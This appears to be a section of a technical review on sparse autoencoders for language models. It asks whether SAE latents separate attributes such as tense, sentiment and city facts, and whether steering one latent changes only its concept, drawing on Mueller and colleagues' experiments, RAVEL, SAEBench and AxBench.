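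## Do attributes separate in practice, and can one be changed alone?

In flat SAEs, most latents respond to a single attribute, but steering one of them usually changes other attributes too. The clearest evidence comes from Mueller and colleagues, who tested several flat designs on sentences with four known attributes. Matryoshka SAEs do better than flat ones on a related benchmark, but nobody seems to have run the same kind of steering experiment on a hierarchical design.

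### Sentences with four known attributes

Mueller and colleagues used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each has a label for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The four attributes overlap without nesting, like colour and shape. To make them harder to separate, the researchers also made training sets in which two values, such as science and positive sentiment, tended to occur together.

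They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained four kinds of SAE on the activations:

- ReLU SAEs with a penalty on the sum of activations
- TopK SAEs with 128 active latents
- SpADE, in which a latent's activation depends on the distance between the input and a learned point
- sparse shift autoencoders, Joshi and colleagues' design, which reconstruct the difference between two activation vectors

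For comparison, they included public SAEs trained on ordinary text and a linear probe for each value, such as "past" or "science".

For each value, they looked for the latent whose activation correlated with it most. TopK and sparse shift autoencoders generally did best among the SAEs they trained, and the public SAEs did about as well. Probes did much better than any of them until the correlation between science and positive sentiment in the training data reached 0.9. The sparse shift autoencoders still did well even when science and positive sentiment always occurred together.

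### How many latents does a concept need?

To find out why the SAEs fell short, Mueller and colleagues trained classifiers to predict each concept from all the latents, and recorded how much each latent contributed. Suppose there are four latents and two concepts, with these shares of importance:

| Latent | Red | Triangular |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

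The disentanglement of a latent depends on its row, and the completeness of a concept depends on its column. After rescaling the row or column to shares p that add up to 1, both scores are

1 + Σ p log p

The base of the logarithm is the number of entries, so the score is 1 if one entry has the whole share and 0 if all the shares are equal. Latents 1, 2 and 3 each matter for only one concept, so each has a disentanglement of 1. "Triangular" has a completeness of 1, but "red" has only 0.5 because two of the four latents share it. If latent 3 mattered equally for both concepts, its disentanglement would be 0.

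All the SAEs had high disentanglement (most latents were informative about one concept) and relatively low completeness (each concept was spread over many latents). The low completeness could partly reflect redundancy, since a classifier may divide the importance among several latents that carry the same information.

A second test avoids this problem by limiting how many latents a probe can use. For most of the SAEs, the probe improved little beyond about ten latents, at which point it did nearly as well as a probe on the full activation vector. With ReLU SAEs, it was still improving at 50. However, these ReLU SAEs were hardly sparse, with 40% to 50% of their latents active at a time, so the result is weak evidence about ReLU SAEs as researchers normally train them.

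Ten latents is a lot for tense, which has only two values. Results on natural text are similar. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) reports that sparse probes on a public flat SAE for Gemma-2-2B reached 72% accuracy with one latent and 85% with five on SAEBench's original classification tasks. On a newer set of 113 datasets, accuracy was 76% with one latent and 80% with five. Someone who looks only at the best latent for a concept will often miss part of it.

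### Steering one attribute

High disentanglement might suggest that steering a latent would change only its own concept. Mueller and colleagues tested this by taking the latent that correlated most with each value and setting it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They decoded the result, added back whatever the SAE had originally failed to reconstruct, and ran the remaining layers. Probes on the last layer then measured how the log-odds of every value had changed. (If a probe gives a value the probability p, its log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)).)

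A latent's selectivity compares the change in its own value with the changes in all unrelated values:

selectivity = |change in own value| / Σ |changes in values of other concepts|

At a selectivity of 1, the target moves as much as all the unrelated values together. Other values of the same concept don't count, since making a sentence more positive should make it less negative. These are the averages for each design, with the best latent in brackets:

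| SAE | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.1 | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.25 (0.36) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.45 (0.60) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.37 (0.80) | 0.36 (0.83) |

The averages run from 0.25 to 0.84, so the unrelated values together always moved more than the target. The ratio is strict, though, because it adds up many small changes. Positive sentiment, for example, has eight unrelated values (two voices, two tenses and four domains), so a latent that moved all of them as much as its target would score 0.125. At 0.25, the average unrelated value moves half as much as the target, and at 0.84, about 15% as much. A shift in tense also counts twice, since making "past" more likely makes "present" less likely.

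A companion score, independence, compares how far a value moves when the researchers steer its own latent with how far it moves when they steer any other concept's latent. Its averages ranged from 0.23 to 0.76. Strong correlations in the training data didn't consistently lower either score, so the side effects can't come mainly from science and positive sentiment appearing together in training.

The result for sparse shift autoencoders is disappointing, given Joshi and colleagues' proof that steering one of the autoencoder's latents changes exactly one concept. The proof assumes concepts with continuous strengths, whereas voice and tense are categories, so the result doesn't contradict it. Mueller and colleagues also paired sentences at random. If each attribute's values are equally common and the attributes are independent, two random sentences differ on average in 2.4 of the four attributes,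 which leaves little sparsity for the method to use.

A latent can respond to one attribute but change several, because its decoder direction can contain more than its encoder responds to. In the corgi example, an absorbing latent is active only on corgis, but steering it also adds "dog". Later layers may also use one direction for several purposes.

These results call for caution because the sentences are artificial and have only four labelled attributes, and the changes were measured in probe scores rather than in the text the model writes. Steering at five times a latent's highest activation also pushes it far outside its normal range. Gentler steering might be more selective, but Mueller and colleagues report selectivity only at this strength.

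### Additive effects can still be unselective

Mueller and colleagues tested whether side effects arise because latents interfere with one another inside the model. They steered two latents separately and both at once, at strengths from 0.1 to 5. The sum of the separate effects predicted the combined effect on science or positive sentiment with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

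So the latents hardly interact, but this doesn't make them selective. Suppose steering latent A raises "red" by 3 and "triangular" by 2, and steering latent B raises "red" by 1 and "triangular" by 4. If steering both raises "red" by 4 and "triangular" by 6, the effects are additive, as they are in any linear system, but each latent still changes both attributes. We therefore need to measure each latent's effect on the output, even with evidence that the two use separate parts of the network or don't interact.

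Additivity makes the side effects predictable, and it might make it possible to cancel them. In this example, steering A at full strength and B at minus one half would raise "red" by 2.5 and leave "triangular" unchanged. Mueller and colleagues used only positive strengths, so it is unclear whether this would work in practice. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) gives some reason for optimism because it found that the effects of steering each of 67 behaviours on the others were regular enough to predict beforehand, although it doesn't address SAE latents in particular.

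### Detecting a concept and controlling it

The latents that correlate most with a concept may be the wrong ones to steer. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that latents that detect a concept in the input rarely control it in the output. They gave each latent two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most when applied directly to the model's output layer.

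The input score is the share of the tokens that most activate the latent that are also among these 20. For the output score, they steered the latent strongly while the model continued the neutral phrase "In my experience," and looked at the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, the score is the increase in

(1 − r/V) × p

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and found that few had both high input scores and high output scores. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between.

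One latent in layer 8 responds to the word "primary". Steering it moderately had no visible effect, and steering it hard made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of zero but promotes "hair", and steering it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Judging latents by the inputs that activate them would have favoured the layer 8 latent.

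Choosing latents by their output scores improved steering. Without any selection, the steered text contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 of a latent's 20 tokens. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. Removing the same number of latents at random made no significant difference. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the latents with the highest statistical scores for a behaviour aren't always the best to steer. It suggests adding latents whose directions are close to a probe's, since feature splitting may have divided the concept among them.

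Better control doesn't necessarily mean fewer side effects. Mueller and colleagues repeated their steering test with latents chosen by their estimated effect on a probe for the concept. The target concept changed much more, but selectivity was generally slightly lower. This makes sense because the latents were chosen for a large effect on the target, regardless of what else they changed. Choosing latents that detect a concept rather than control it may explain why some steering fails, but it doesn't seem to explain why steering one attribute changes others.

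### Moving Paris to Japan

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests separation with facts instead of sentence attributes. For example, it tests whether we can change the continent a language model gives for Paris (Europe) without changing the language (French).

The test works by swapping. The model reads "Paris is in the continent of", and the experimenters replace the part of its activation that supposedly represents the continent with the corresponding part from a sentence about Tokyo. If the model now answers "Asia", the swap has worked. They make the same swap in a prompt about the language spoken in Paris, where the answer should still be "French". This gives two scores:

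- cause: the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the new value
- isolation: the share of swaps that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over the other attributes

The disentanglement score in RAVEL is the average of the two. Mueller and colleagues use the same name for a different score, which doesn't involve any intervention. Swapping keeps activations closer to their normal range than setting a latent to five times its maximum does.

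Huang and colleagues used cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. On Llama2-7B, a language model from Meta, they compared an SAE of 16,384 latents with several other methods:

| Method | What its training uses | Score, new entities | Score, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole vector | nothing | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| SAE | unlabelled activations | 48.6% | 46.8% |
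| Adversarial linear probe | attribute labels | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | correct answers after a swap | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | the same, plus attributes that should not change | 60.1% | 65.6% |

DAS searches for a small set of directions whose swap produces the desired answer. The multi-task version also penalises changes to other attributes, and this direct training for isolation made a clear difference. The SAE did better than swapping everything, but its training does not reward isolation. The researchers also gave it some help from labels by using a classifier to pick the latents for each attribute.

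Even the best method separated language from continent but not country from language, or latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the model itself doesn't keep them separate. If so, no SAE could separate them by finding better latents. The isolation score for country also rose with depth, from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so an SAE on an early layer may fail because the model hasn't separated the attributes yet.

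Some of the attributes are nested, which makes the isolation score harder to interpret. For example, a city's country determines its continent. If a swap makes the model place Paris in Japan, a consistent model should also place it in Asia, but RAVEL counts the change of continent as a failure and would give a perfect score only if the model still placed Paris in Europe.

### Matryoshka SAEs on the same test

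SAEBench includes a version of RAVEL for cities and Nobel laureates, with three attributes each. Karvonen and colleagues train a mask on 7,000 examples to choose which latents to swap, rewarding both cause and isolation. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs scored best of the seven designs at ordinary sparsity levels (L0 between about 40 and 200). Above an L0 of about 200, they often lost their lead. The results for each design appear only in charts, so it is hard to tell how large the lead was. A supervised method combining multi-task DAS with a learned mask scored 0.87.

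This comes closest to testing whether a hierarchical design lets someone change one attribute alone, and the result is encouraging. However, the mask can select a group of any number of latents, so a good score doesn't show that any attribute has one latent or even a few. The test also covers only six attributes.

Across designs, RAVEL scores tended to be highest when L0 was above 400, far higher than researchers normally use. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that strong sparsity forces several concepts into one latent, such as "red" and "triangle" into a "red triangle" latent. If so, the usual preference for sparse codes may make attributes harder to change separately.

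Chanin checked how reliable SAEBench's measures are. Five runs of RAVEL on the same flat SAE averaged 0.706 with a standard deviation of 0.001, so even a difference of 0.004 between two SAEs is unlikely to be noise. It is less certain that the score measures the right thing. Chanin tested other measures on artificial data with known features, but could not do this for RAVEL because it works only on a real language model.

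Matryoshka SAEs had done well on two erasure tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, but both tests failed the audit. With 500 latents zeroed, scores on both got worse as an SAE's training progressed. On the artificial data, a perfect SAE scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends against using either test. Bussmann and colleagues' erasure results are therefore weak evidence that nested training isolates concepts, or that its benefits outweigh feature hedging.

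The evidence from RAVEL on hierarchical designs is mixed. Luo and colleagues' HSAE mostly scored below separately trained SAEs. Nested reconstruction losses may help separate attributes, but a hierarchy doesn't do so automatically.

### Are simpler methods better?

Someone who already knows which concept they want can train a probe for it, or subtract the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. This difference vector needs labelled examples but no SAE. Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods in this situation because their probes found the four attributes much more reliably than SAE latents did. Chanin cites a 2025 study in which plain logistic regression also beat classifiers built on SAE latents, even when training data were scarce or had wrong labels.

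For steering, Arad and colleagues reproduce the results of AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that uses 500 concepts. A language model rates whether the steered text contains the concept, is fluent and follows the user's instruction, each from 0 to 2, and the score combines the three ratings. These are the results on two layers of Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
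| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained with some labels) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference vector | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latent, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latent, Arad and colleagues, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latent, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues say their method improves SAE steering two to three times, but this compares their selected latents with AxBench's original figures. Compared with their own unselected latents, the improvement is a factor of 1.9 on layer 20 and 1.2 on layer 31. The selection also drops every concept whose latent has a low output score, whereas the other methods have to handle all the concepts. SAE latents can steer well for some concepts, but the table doesn't show that they match supervised directions overall. Prompting the model works far better than any of these methods.

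AxBench also provides little evidence about selectivity, because it steers one concept at a time and doesn't measure the effect on others. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) extends this kind of evaluation to side effects on factual knowledge, truthfulness and social bias, again for 500 concepts, but a method could pass such tests and still change tense whenever it changes sentiment. Mueller and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how SAEs compare with probes either, because their selectivity table covers only SAEs. Adding a probe's direction might have had just as many side effects. RAVEL does compare SAEs with supervised methods on isolation, and the advantage of supervision was largest when training explicitly protected the other attributes.

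The main argument for SAEs is that they can suggest concepts nobody has listed in advance, which a probe can't find. This holds even if adjusting an SAE's latents is a poor way to control the model.

### Hierarchical designs and selective steering

Mueller and colleagues did not test Matryoshka SAE, H-SAE, HSAE or Tree SAE, and no published study seems to have tested steering in such a design with several labelled concepts. The letter experiments with AG-SAE come close, but they did not include a check for side effects.

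Steering HSAE's corgi latent should add p + c, which includes "dog", while steering an H-SAE's corgi sublatent should add only c. Adding only c looks more selective, and it might be what we want on a sentence about a poodle. On a sentence about a cat, though, it would add a corgi's distinguishing features without adding "dog", a combination that never occurs in ordinary text. With nested concepts, a change in the parent isn't always a side effect, so the selectivity ratio would need to treat parents separately.

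Grandien and colleagues suggest that when the parent and child concepts are already known to make sense, the most relevant scores for steering are those for how the two latents activate together. These scores seem reasonable for deciding which latents belong to a concept, but they may not predict what steering will do. The disentanglement score also depends only on activations, and it failed to predict selectivity in Mueller and colleagues' flat SAEs.
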